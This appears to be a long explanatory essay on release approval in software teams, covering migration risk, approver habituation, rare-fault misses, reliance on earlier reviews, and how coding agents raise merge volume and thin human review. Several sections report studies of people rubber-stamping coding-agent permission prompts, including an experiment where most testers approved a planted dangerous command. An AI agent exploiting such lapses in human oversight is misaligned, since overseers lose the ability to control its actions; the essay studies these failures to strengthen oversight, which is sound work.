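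A program can filter database migrations as it filters plans. It should first list commands that drop a table or column or delete rows, because a rollback can't undo them, and then commands that lock or rewrite a large table. It should check which migrations have already run on the production database, since a failed deployment may have applied some of them.

SQL still isn't a forecast, because the same three commands take milliseconds on a small table and minutes on a large one. The best substitute is to run the migration on a recent copy of production and time it. A team that restores a backup every night, as Grigorev now does, already has such a copy. The entry for #823 could then read:

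```
#823  Add settlement date column
      Table "payments", 40 million rows
      Blocks all reads and writes while it runs
      Took 6 min 40 s on last night's copy of production
```

The approver can then ask for a version that fills in the dates in small batches, or move the release to a quiet hour. She also has to read #823 alongside #815. If Terraform replaces the database first, the migration will run on an empty table, finish almost instantly, and be marked as successful in the deployment log.

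## Why do approvers stop looking?

Suppose the payments team adopts the approval page with the database warning at the top. The approver reads it closely the first time, partly because it's new. By the hundredth release she has seen dozens of pages on which nothing was seriously wrong, and she has other work waiting. Whether she still reads the next one depends on her habits, her incentives and her trust in her colleagues, and a better page has only a limited effect on those.

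Psychologists have studied people who search X-rays for rare objects, and software researchers have studied developers who review pull requests or answer requests from coding agents, but none of the research in this section followed release approvers. This research is good evidence that attention fails in certain conditions, but weaker evidence about how often it fails when people approve releases.

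### Requests that are nearly always harmless

Coding agents are useful for studying how people approve things because many of them ask for approval so often. A permission prompt is an agent's request to run a command or change a file, and the agent waits until the developer allows or refuses it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts. The figure probably dates from around March 2026, when Anthropic launched the feature, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave 97%. The rise could be a real change or a different way of counting.

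Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate alone is weak evidence that approvers have stopped looking. An experiment in the August article gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

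The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, in which people respond less to a stimulus that keeps repeating without consequence. But about five testers in six approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so most of the failure was there from the start. They may have brought the habit from their own work, or they may not have cared much about a test environment that held none of their code. The article also argues for Anthropic's own product, an automated check that replaces the prompts and blocked 89% of the same commands. It doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If testers who worked through more prompts were less careful to begin with, the decline within a session is smaller than it looks.

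Many users go further and stop the questions from appearing. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had made it broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same behaviour in 80 of the 290 reports it analysed. Those users accepted the risk because otherwise they would have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

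The same analysis linked 31 reports to prompts that showed a command without its effects. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The hash 9be47d1 also doesn't show what approving it would do. Approvers who learn nothing from reading requests have a sensible reason to stop reading them, and they can stop well before they get tired.

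Some developers admit that they don't read permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% believed that they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Another question found that 33.6% had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". However, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

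### Faults that hardly ever appear

People miss a larger share of the things they look for when those things are rare, even with unlimited time to search. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported this effect in laboratory searches. In an artificial baggage-screening task, observers missed targets four times as often when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. In a game where players looked for 78 illegal items, they spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

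Professionals also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 images in one sitting, where half showed cancer. The group missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were detectable. Rarity wasn't the only difference between the settings, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. But the researchers argue that motivation should have favoured the clinic, where the radiologists believed the patients were real.

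When bad cases are rare, a person looking for them might become worse at telling bad cases from good ones, or might demand more evidence before calling a case bad. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate the two. Rarity made people demand much more evidence (an effect of 1.80 on a standardised scale, where 0.8 usually counts as large), but it had no reliable effect on their ability to tell the cases apart (0.13, which could be chance). Smaller studies reported larger effects, so publication bias has probably inflated the 1.80. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people, though both explanations may apply to the same person on different days.

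A release approver who demands more evidence of a problem before objecting might see "replace database" on the page and assume that somebody has planned for it. She notices and understands the warning, but after ninety good releases she finds the harmless explanation more believable than she would have on her first day.

Immediate feedback makes the shift stronger, according to Caruso and colleagues, probably because people keep hearing that their "nothing here" was right. A release approver gets similar feedback, but more slowly. Each time an afternoon passes without trouble after a deployment, she learns that approving it was fine, even if she never read the page.

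Better testing and merge review make bad releases rarer, but they also make the approver more likely to approve the ones that remain. This effect is also hard to counter. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt that tried seven remedies, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only mixing in bursts of common targets with feedback raised detection, and it also produced more false alarms.

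### Tests and colleagues who checked first

The approver of the payments release knows that the tests passed and that somebody reviewed each change. This is reassuring, and reassurance reduces checking.

Psychologists have known for decades that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reviews that work alongside newer studies of AI tools. In one, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. In another, developers who struggled to review unfamiliar agent-written code sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. The payments approver could make the same mistake with tests that ran on an empty database.

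Wu and colleagues also cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the less often an automated system fails, the less practice people get at catching the failures that remain. If a pipeline stops every ordinary bug, the approver sees only unusual ones. She may have approved releases for two years without seeing an infrastructure plan that would destroy data.

People also rely on each other to catch faults. If two inspectors each catch 70% of faults and work independently, they both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so together they catch 91%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, uses this calculation to show the expected benefit of a double check, then reviews how often people fall short of it. In two aviation studies, pairs detected no more autopilot failures than people working alone. In experiments with a simulated chemical plant,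 people cross-checked the automated decisions less when they had a partner, and in one of these experiments the pair together checked no more than a single person did.

In Cymek's own experiments, two people took turns inspecting images that resembled mammograms. When the second inspectors couldn't see the first inspectors' marks, nobody reduced their effort. When the second inspectors could see the marks, they spent significantly less time searching, but they still found about as many targets as the first inspectors did. The pairs also still outperformed people working alone.

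A release approver also comes second and sees the earlier result, but she is worse placed than Cymek's inspectors. Their partners had marked suspicious places for them to check, while a green tick or the words "Reviewed by Joris" imply that she doesn't need to look. The earlier checks are probably reliable, too, which can make things worse. In an older document-checking study that Cymek describes, the second checker spent less time and missed more errors when the first was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable.

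### The price of saying no

If the approver delays a good release, she faces the consequences immediately. Several colleagues have to wait, one of them may have promised a customer a fix by that afternoon, and she has to explain a worry that turned out to be nothing. If she approves a bad release, the harm to the company may be much greater, but she shares the blame with the author, the merge reviewer and whoever wrote the tests.

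Decision theory makes the effect of these costs exact. Someone who wants to minimise the expected cost should stop a release when

P(what she sees | bad) / P(what she sees | good) > odds that a release is good × cost of stopping a good one / cost of passing a bad one

In the earlier invented example, 5 releases in 100 are bad, so the odds that a release is good are 19 to 1. Suppose a bad release costs the company ten times as much as a needless delay. The company's threshold is then 19 × 1/10 = 1.9, so it wants the approver to stop a release on any sign that is at least about twice as common in bad releases as in good ones. If the two mistakes feel equally unpleasant to her, her own threshold is 19. If she sees a warning that is six times as common in bad releases, the company would want her to stop the release, but she would approve it even though she read the page properly.

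Under the same formula, the company's own threshold rises as bad releases become rarer. If they fall to 1 in 100, the threshold reaches 9.9, and approving despite that warning becomes the right decision for the company too.

Changing the rewards seems to help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. On real teams, incentives often discourage careful review. Half the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and those who felt more pressure to keep up with others agreed more strongly.

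### Reviewers who see the same agents for months

The most direct evidence that reviewers change with experience is the merge review study by Yu and colleagues, described earlier, in which approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The study covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests. Coding agents opened these pull requests over about seven months of 2025, in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars.

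Between the earlier and later reviews, the share that asked for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most reviews in both periods only left comments, without approving or asking for changes. The researchers also split each person's history into tenths. From the first tenth to the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. About half the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% didn't change.

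The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review also grew, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This measures how long the pull request sat there, not how long anyone spent reading it, so reviewers could still have been rushing. Yu and colleagues suspect that a growing queue caused the longer wait.

The researchers tested some simpler explanations. The pull requests hadn't become smaller. Reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything either, judging by 6,618 pull requests that people had written in the same repositories. In January 2025 reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' work and 37.8% of people's, but by June they approved the agents' work about ten percentage points more often than people's. The gap was wider in July, but that figure is based on only 207 reviews of human-written work. For each reviewer, the researchers also estimated separately how approval changed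 with the number of reviews done and with the date. It changed with the number of reviews but hardly at all with the date.

The study's case for habituation rests mainly on the fall in comments, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. Reviewers mostly comment when they find something to comment on, so if the agents' code had improved, a reviewer who read every line just as carefully would also have approved more and commented less. The comparison with human-written work has the same problem, because the gap would also widen if agents improved and people didn't. The test that separates experience from date is more useful, but a typical reviewer in the study had only 17 reviews, spread over months in which experience increased along with the date. Experience can also improve the code itself, since a developer who has reviewed forty of an agent's pull requests has probably learned to give it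 better instructions.

The rise also varied by agent. It was 9.1 points for reviewers of GitHub Copilot, clearly more than chance. The estimates for Devin, Codex and Cursor were smaller or slightly negative, and all were consistent with no change.

Agarwal and colleagues present their finding that agent-written pull requests increasingly got a human review as contrary to Yu and colleagues' result. The two findings may be compatible. Yu and colleagues measured what reviewers did during reviews in the first seven months of 2025, while Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed at all, mostly after that period. A team could start requiring a review of every agent-written change and get many quick reviews.

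### Trust that the agents may have earned

A plausible rival explanation is that reviewers look less because they have learned, correctly, that there is less to find. All four agents that Yu and colleagues compared received updates during 2025.

Careful reading also takes time. If one in 1,000 of an agent's commands is dangerous and each command takes 20 seconds to read carefully, a developer spends about five and a half hours reading for every dangerous command she meets. That would be a waste of time on a disposable test machine but well worth it on a laptop with access to the production database. A developer who skims in the first case and reads carefully in the second is using her attention well, although her acceptance rate could be 97% in both.

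Some of the evidence fits this account. According to Anthropic, the users who refuse only 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, so they seem to look when a request involves a real choice. Evans and colleagues call the response to rare targets "probably adaptive" in most natural circumstances, since an ambiguous sign of a very rare event is usually a false alarm. But they doubt that it is adaptive in cancer screening, where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

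The experiment with planted commands counts against this explanation. Trust based on experience should not extend to an obviously dangerous command, yet 86% of the testers approved one. But they were working in someone else's test environment, so this isn't decisive either.

Approval rates and comment counts can't settle the question, because both explanations predict the same changes in them. Other measurements would come out differently:

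| Measurement | If the trust is earned | If attention has lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults planted on purpose | Reviewers keep catching them | Reviewers catch fewer as their experience grows |
| Time spent reading | Falls mainly for low-risk changes | Falls for risky changes too |
| Bugs later traced to approved changes | Steady or falling | Rising, unless the agents improve just as fast |
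| After an agent gets noticeably worse | Scrutiny recovers | Scrutiny stays low |

Planted faults would give the most convincing evidence, because the researcher knows the right answer in advance. Evans and colleagues suggest routinely inserting known cases into breast screening as an audit, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tests the use of known targets to keep searchers alert. A software team could do the same in merge review if it kept the planted bugs out of the main codebase. To track attention over time, it would have to repeat this with the same reviewers for months, whereas Anthropic's testers each saw one planted command.

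Researchers could make some progress with existing records by comparing new and experienced reviewers in the same month, on the same agent and the same kind of repository. If only the code had improved, both groups would approve about equally often. If experienced reviewers approved more, something about the reviewers must have changed. That change could be well-founded confidence, so researchers would also need to know how many bugs each group let through.

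### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues studied a different failure, in which the same person is careful about one thing and careless about the next. In August and September 2026 they surveyed developers who use coding agents, recruited through social media and an online research panel. They kept 203 of the 583 responses after strict checks for careless and automated answers. The developers reported how thoroughly they reviewed agents' code and how often they approved each of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The actions included reading secrets, using the internet, running destructive commands and changing production configuration.

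Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other developers it was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. Knowing that a developer reviewed code carefully was therefore almost no help in predicting whether they also looked closely at actions. The actions approved without close review varied widely in risk. Across the whole sample, 36% of developers often approved internet and tool access this way, and 21% did so for reading secrets or other sensitive files.

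Developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve some actions without close review (70%, against 43% of those who knew of none). The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who work on safety-critical systems also reported more unread approvals than others for six of the seven kinds of action. The researchers suggest that some of these people may watch the agent as it works and interrupt it when necessary, so the approval prompt matters less to them.

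One habit, inspecting diffs, did go with closer review. Developers who did this were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without a close look, including changes to deployment, infrastructure, databases and production configuration. The researchers think a diff may help by giving people something concrete to check. Or careful people may tend both to open diffs and to read prompts, although the weak result for careful code reviewers in general is some evidence against this. The team tested 76 pairings of a review practice with a kind of action and found six significant links, four of which involved inspecting diffs. One of the other two was unexpected, since developers who consulted documentation were more likely to approve reading secrets without close review.

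These findings are self-reported and come from a single point in time. The survey also didn't cover which commands people had approved in advance through settings. Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be reasonable.

### How far this carries over to release approval

Merge reviewers see a diff by default. On most of the platforms described earlier, release approvers see only a hash and a button, so they had nothing to look at in the first place. The findings about declining attention apply mainly to teams that give approvers something to read.

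Release approvers also tend to decide less often. Someone working with an agent may answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while many release approvers decide once a day or once a week. The drop after 50 prompts in one session probably matters little for them. It matters more for a team that deploys twenty times a day, and coding agents may push more teams toward that pace. A weekly schedule doesn't protect against the effect of rarity, which appeared among radiologists who encountered the planted cancers over nine months. Targets made up 2% to 5% of the items in most of the laboratory studies, and bad releases could easily make up a similar share of what a release approver sees.

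In other respects the release approver's position is worse. A developer who refuses a permission prompt mostly delays her own work, but an approver who rejects the payments release holds up 23 changes and everyone waiting for them. She comes after the authors, the tests and the merge reviewers, so she can rely on far more people and tools than a developer alone with an agent. Her job also resembles approving an action more than reviewing code, because she authorises an effect on production, and some of what makes it dangerous, such as the payment records in the old database, isn't in any diff. If the split that Wu and colleagues found holds for release approvals, an engineer known for thorough merge reviews could still be a careless release approver.

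Social pressure to avoid delay and reliance on earlier checks therefore probably matter more at most release gates than fatigue in the narrow sense, although nobody seems to have measured their effects there. Sending fewer requests may not be enough, because an approver who sees one release a week may still approve it without looking if eight colleagues are waiting and every check has passed. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in automating approvals, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but this only helps if they read what they approve.

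## What changes when coding agents raise the number of merges?

The approver of the payments release had ten minutes for 23 changes, and she could rely on the colleagues who had reviewed them one by one. A team that uses coding agents may merge two or three times as many changes in a week, which leaves its reviewers less time for each. Its approver then has more changes to consider and less reason to rely on the earlier reviews.

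### A company that set out to double its merges

The most detailed record of these changes comes from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months by using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company bought AI coding tools without limits on their use and later gave outside researchers its pull request history and tool logs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

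The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The number of active developers also grew, so the total volume of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. These overall figures cover the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after first using an AI tool, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. At the level of use in April 2026, the main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. However, developers chose when to start, and other ways of making the comparison gave smaller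 effects, one of which could be due to chance. For release approvers, the total matters more than the cause, because 3.1 times as many changes were heading for production either way.

The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by moving review to software:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
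| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues call a human review "substantive" if it includes a comment written by a person. That's a rough test, since a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to add. But the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention and approved the rest without comment.

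Waiting times fit this account. In 2025, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge reached about 66 hours. It fell in 2026, but reviewers hadn't caught up. For pull requests that got a substantive human review, the 90th percentile was still about 73 hours, compared with 63 before merges rose. The overall figure improved because more changes skipped that review, and late in the study the company began letting AI review approve some changes automatically. As a result, the changes people read most carefully take longer to reach the release gate than unread ones.

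Human review also became less common for changes that agents didn't write. A change the company had labelled as AI-authored was about as likely to get a human review as another change by the same author in the same month. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the label, so flagging agent-written changes on the approval page would flag nearly everything and wouldn't show approvers which changes nobody had read.

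### Why the flat revert rate is only mildly reassuring

The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if less review had let many more faults through. He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair agent-written changes soon after merging them. Within a week, the same author merged a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but also merged a new feature 4.8 points more often, so these authors were mostly just busier.

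This is real evidence, and it counts against the idea that quality collapses as soon as people stop commenting. Perhaps the missing reviews hadn't been catching much that leads to a revert, or perhaps the AI reviewers caught it instead. He and colleagues claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality, and they list several reasons for caution:

- The company may have applied its label to safer changes.
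- The share of reverts can fall simply because the total number of pull requests is growing.
- Reverts and quick fixes miss incidents, slow damage to the codebase, and defects that nobody has noticed yet.
- The company was unusually favourable ground for AI, with many new repositories and no spending limits.

The number of reverts can also rise when the share of merges that are reverted does not. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times. Somebody responsible for the payments service would care about the number of reverts, since each fault affects customers separately.

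### Thinner reviews elsewhere

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026. It covers 224 organisations with open-source AI projects, which merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests a quarter. By the end of the period, the study detected AI use in 17% of pull requests, which is a minimum because many people leave no trace.

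People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no detected AI use, the same as in early 2024. For AI-assisted ones, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed that gap, so a few prolific people may account for most of it. Review coverage was lowest for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Human review of their work fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Among repositories that stayed active throughout, the drop was smaller, to a median of 40%.

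Comments per line fell much further than coverage. By June 2026, reviewers left 36% as many comments per thousand changed lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had in early 2024, and 46% as many on the others. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code. If the number of comments had stayed about the same while the code nearly tripled, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. So reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before, as at the company that doubled its merges, but on more code. Bodkin and colleagues use the trend to argue for a new kind of audit in which developers must explain their agents' work, but the figures don't depend on that proposal.

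Older data looks worse. In *On Autopilot* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026), which covers open-source projects mostly in 2025, 79% of the merged pull requests that people opened with an agent's help got no comment or review from anyone else, compared with 19.8% of those that people opened without one. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers gave agents mostly easy tasks, which would need less review. Pull requests that agents opened under their own accounts nearly always got some human response, perhaps because maintainers could see that no person was vouching for them.

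The coverage figures disagree with each other and with the earlier finding by Agarwal and colleagues that only about 14% of merged agent-written pull requests lacked a human review by early 2026. The studies use different samples and define an independent reviewer differently. The figures for review depth are more consistent. A release approver should therefore worry more about how thoroughly Joris reviewed a change than about whether "Reviewed by Joris" appears on it.

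Some teams won't face the problem, because their merges haven't risen. The consultancy Thoughtworks discusses data from CircleCI, a pipeline vendor, covering 28 million runs. Activity rose 59% on average in a year, but the median team ran 15% more work on its branches and 7% less on its main codebase. For that team, agents have produced more proposals but slightly fewer merges, so its releases needn't grow. Both companies sell help with delivery bottlenecks, so there is reason to read their interpretation carefully, but the decline is evidence against assuming that more code always means more releases.

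### What reviewers find helpful

Newman and three colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers in July and August 2026. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft. Of those asked, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. Oversized changes had become more common, according to 60%, while 13% said they had become less common. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted to had become more frequent for 47% and less frequent for 19%.

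Most respondents thought that AI had made their own reviewing better and faster, yet those who used it for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The interviews suggest that people turn to the tools because they have a lot to review, so the difference doesn't mean that the tools make keeping up harder. Still, a team can't assume that turning on an AI reviewer has restored its reviewing capacity.

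About 640 respondents said which other strategies they had seen in use and picked the two most helpful. These are eight of the fourteen:

| Strategy | Used it or saw it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors check their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
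| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be ready, with a passing build, before anyone reviews it | 41% | 15% |
| The tool blocks changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| Training, or sessions for sharing tools and knowledge | 12% | 10% |
| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

The last column favours strategies that many people have seen. Training ranks low in it, but nearly everyone who had encountered training chose it, assuming that those who chose it had also encountered it. Meetings about culture were fairly common, but almost nobody chose them. As Newman and colleagues point out, these are opinions about helpfulness. Nobody has measured whether the strategies catch more faults.

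The most popular strategies put the work back on the author, which helps the release approver too. If Lena has written down why she added the settlement date column and what she assumed about the existing database, the approver can compare her notes with the plan to replace the database. Size limits are less useful at the release gate. Splitting a 400-line change into four makes each one easier to review, but the release still contains the same 400 lines, listed under four titles.

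None of the fourteen strategies concerns releases, although some of the interviews do. One developer's team had several interdependent pull requests open at once, and nobody could know what merging any one of them would do. Another developer described an agent's fix that worked for the case it was written for but broke how nearly everyone else viewed their mail, which the team discovered only after merging it. A release approver sees the merged result, so in principle she is well placed to notice faults like these if she has enough time to look for them.

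### More delivery and less stability

DORA's surveys cover what happens after the merge, measuring throughput (how quickly and efficiently a team delivers software) and instability (failed releases and the work of repairing them). In 2024 greater AI use was associated with lower throughput. In 2025 it was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability, according to DORA's *2025 State of AI Assisted Software Development* (2025). Google Cloud (2025), which runs the research, blames weak controls, saying that without strong automated testing, good version control and fast feedback, "an increase in change volume leads to instability". DORA's Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, similarly says that the loss of stability often appears where a team's foundations aren't solid.

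DORA writes that AI "increases" instability, but a survey cannot establish that AI is the cause. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) calls the link a correlation. The estimate compares two people with the same traits, environment and processes, one of whom uses more AI, and RedMonk quotes the outcomes that the heavier user "will report". Respondents are therefore reporting instability on their own teams, and teams that are already struggling might use AI more.

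DORA's 2026 report on the return on investment from AI describes an early dip in productivity. @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), a Japanese trade press summary, gives three reasons: people need time to learn, they have more code to verify, and testing and change approval become bottlenecks when developers write code much faster. DORA advises organisations to expand testing and approval capacity in advance. Adding test machines is easy enough, but an approver who gets three times as many changes has no more time to review them.

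DORA's results seem to conflict with the flat revert rate at the company that doubled its merges. The results may differ because the organisations do, since that company had modern tools and plenty of money. But both results could also be true of a single team, because the revert rate is measured per change and the failure rate per release.

### Bigger releases, or more of them

A release's batch size is the rate of merging multiplied by the time since the last release. When the rate rises, either the batches grow or the releases come more often. Suppose the payments team releases once a week, each change has a 1% chance of being bad, and the changes are independent of each other. The 1% is an assumption, chosen to keep the sums simple. For a release with n changes,

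P(at least one bad change) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

A release with 23 changes has a 21% chance of containing a bad one, and a release with 46 has a 37% chance. In her ten minutes, the approver has 26 seconds per change if there are 23 and 13 seconds if there are 46. If the payments team's merges grew 3.1 times, as that company's did, the release would hold 71 changes. It would have a 51% chance of containing a bad one, and she would have about eight seconds per change.

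The share of bad changes stays at 1% in all three cases, so a team could report a flat revert rate while the share of its releases that go wrong rose from 21% to 51%. This may be part of what DORA's respondents are noticing, though DORA's figures aren't enough to confirm it.

The result doesn't depend much on the 1%. When bad changes are rare, doubling the batch size nearly doubles the share of bad releases. An earlier example assumed that 5 releases in 100 were bad, which for a batch of 23 is about 0.2% per change. A release of 46 is good only if both halves are, and 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.90, so nearly 10 releases in 100 would be bad.

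The table shows what the team could do in a week with 46 merges instead of 23, if the approver spends ten minutes on each request:

| Arrangement | Requests a week | Chance that a release has a bad change | Time per change | Her time per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, 23 merges | 1 | 21% | 26 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Same schedule, batch of 46 | 1 | 37% | 13 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Same batch size, two releases | 2 | 21% each | 26 seconds | 20 minutes |
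| One change per release | 46 | 1% each | 10 minutes | 7 hours 40 minutes |

Keeping the weekly schedule is the easiest choice, partly because it requires no decision. The approver still gets one request a week with one hash and one button, though her work has doubled. On most of the platforms described earlier, the form would look the same for 46 changes as for 23.

Keeping the batch size the same means asking the approver twice as often. The same 46 changes still go out each week, with the same 37% chance that at least one is bad. But when a release fails, the team has 23 changes to check instead of 46, and a rollback removes about half as many good changes. The approver can also keep reading for 26 seconds per change, if she spends the extra ten minutes a week. Repeated requests also affect attention, and colleagues who were happy to wait for one weekly approval may be less patient with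 two.

Releasing each change separately makes each release easy to review, but the approver would spend a full working day each week repeating merge review, which is impractical. It is then hard to justify having a person approve every release, and teams that release this often usually rely on automatic checks instead. It is a separate question whether approvals at any batch size prevent enough bad releases to justify the effort.

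Slow approvals also make batches bigger. If the team merges 46 changes in a 40-hour week and an approval takes one working day, about nine more changes accumulate during the wait. At 71 merges a week, the same wait adds about 14.

### Where the assumption of independence fails

The 21% figure assumes that whether one of the 23 changes is bad has no bearing on the others. With coding agents, one bad change often makes it more likely that others are bad too. Suppose the nine agent-written changes in the payments release all followed the same project instructions, and a mistake there would spoil all nine. If the nine were always either all good or all bad, they would count as one chance instead of nine, and the probability that the release contains a bad change would fall from 21% to 14%. But when the mistake did occur, the release would have nine bad changes, and the reviewers who accepted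 the first may well have accepted the rest for the same reason.

If the average stays at 1%, clustering of this kind can only lower the chance of at least one bad change. No pattern of dependence can push that chance above 23% (23 times 1%), so 21% is close to the worst case for faults within single changes. The formula doesn't count faults caused by interactions between changes.

Lena's migration (#823), for example, works unless #815 replaces the database first. A release of 23 changes has 253 possible pairs, and one of 46 has 1,035, so doubling the batch size roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could collide. If one pair in 10,000 collided badly (another invented figure), the chance of at least one such collision would rise from 2.5% to nearly 10%. Most pairs of changes are unrelated, but merge reviewers rarely look at pairs at all.

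The 1% share of bad changes probably doesn't stay constant either. If doubling the volume makes merge review less thorough, and that raises the share to 1.5%, a release of 46 changes has a 50% chance of containing at least one bad change, instead of 37%. The flat revert rate is some evidence that the rise is small, at least in the short run and in a well-equipped company.

A longer batch of changes can help the team because it may include fixes for its own faults. For example, an engineer might find a fault in change 4 while testing and fix it in change 19. At the company that doubled its merges, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew an estimated 2.6 times, more than other kinds of pull request. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. If many fixed new faults before release, those faults would never have reached customers.

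The approval page ranks changes by risk, which makes up for some of the lost time. The ranking helps less when the release grows to 71 changes and the number of changes at the top of the page rises from five to about fifteen.

### When the approver is the first person to look

Release approval began as a second look, or even a third. The author had read the code, a colleague had reviewed it, and the approver could concentrate on the release as a whole. The review figures from the company that doubled its merges suggest what happens to that arrangement. Applied to the payments service, they give roughly this:

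| | 23 changes, earlier review rates | 71 changes, later review rates |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 9 | 15 |
| Silently approved by a person | 11 | 33 |
| No human review | 3 | 23 |

The larger release has as many changes without a human review as the smaller one had in total. Some developers will have read their agents' code before submitting it, but others, as one interviewee told Newman and colleagues, submit whatever the agent produced without reading it and expect other people to be "the checks and balances". If an AI system reviews the code and approves it automatically, the next person in the process is the release approver, who is trusting the merge reviewers.

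The approver is in a poor position to give a first review. The merge reviewer had one change of perhaps 60 lines, whose author was working on it that day, and could ask for a small revision. The approver has 71 changes, some of them a week old, and can only approve or reject the whole release. If she finds a fault in #817, she can't leave it out, because #831 depends on it. Somebody has to undo both, rebuild the release and ask her again, while everyone whose change was fine waits. Larger batches make refusing more disruptive, and also make it more likely that she should refuse.

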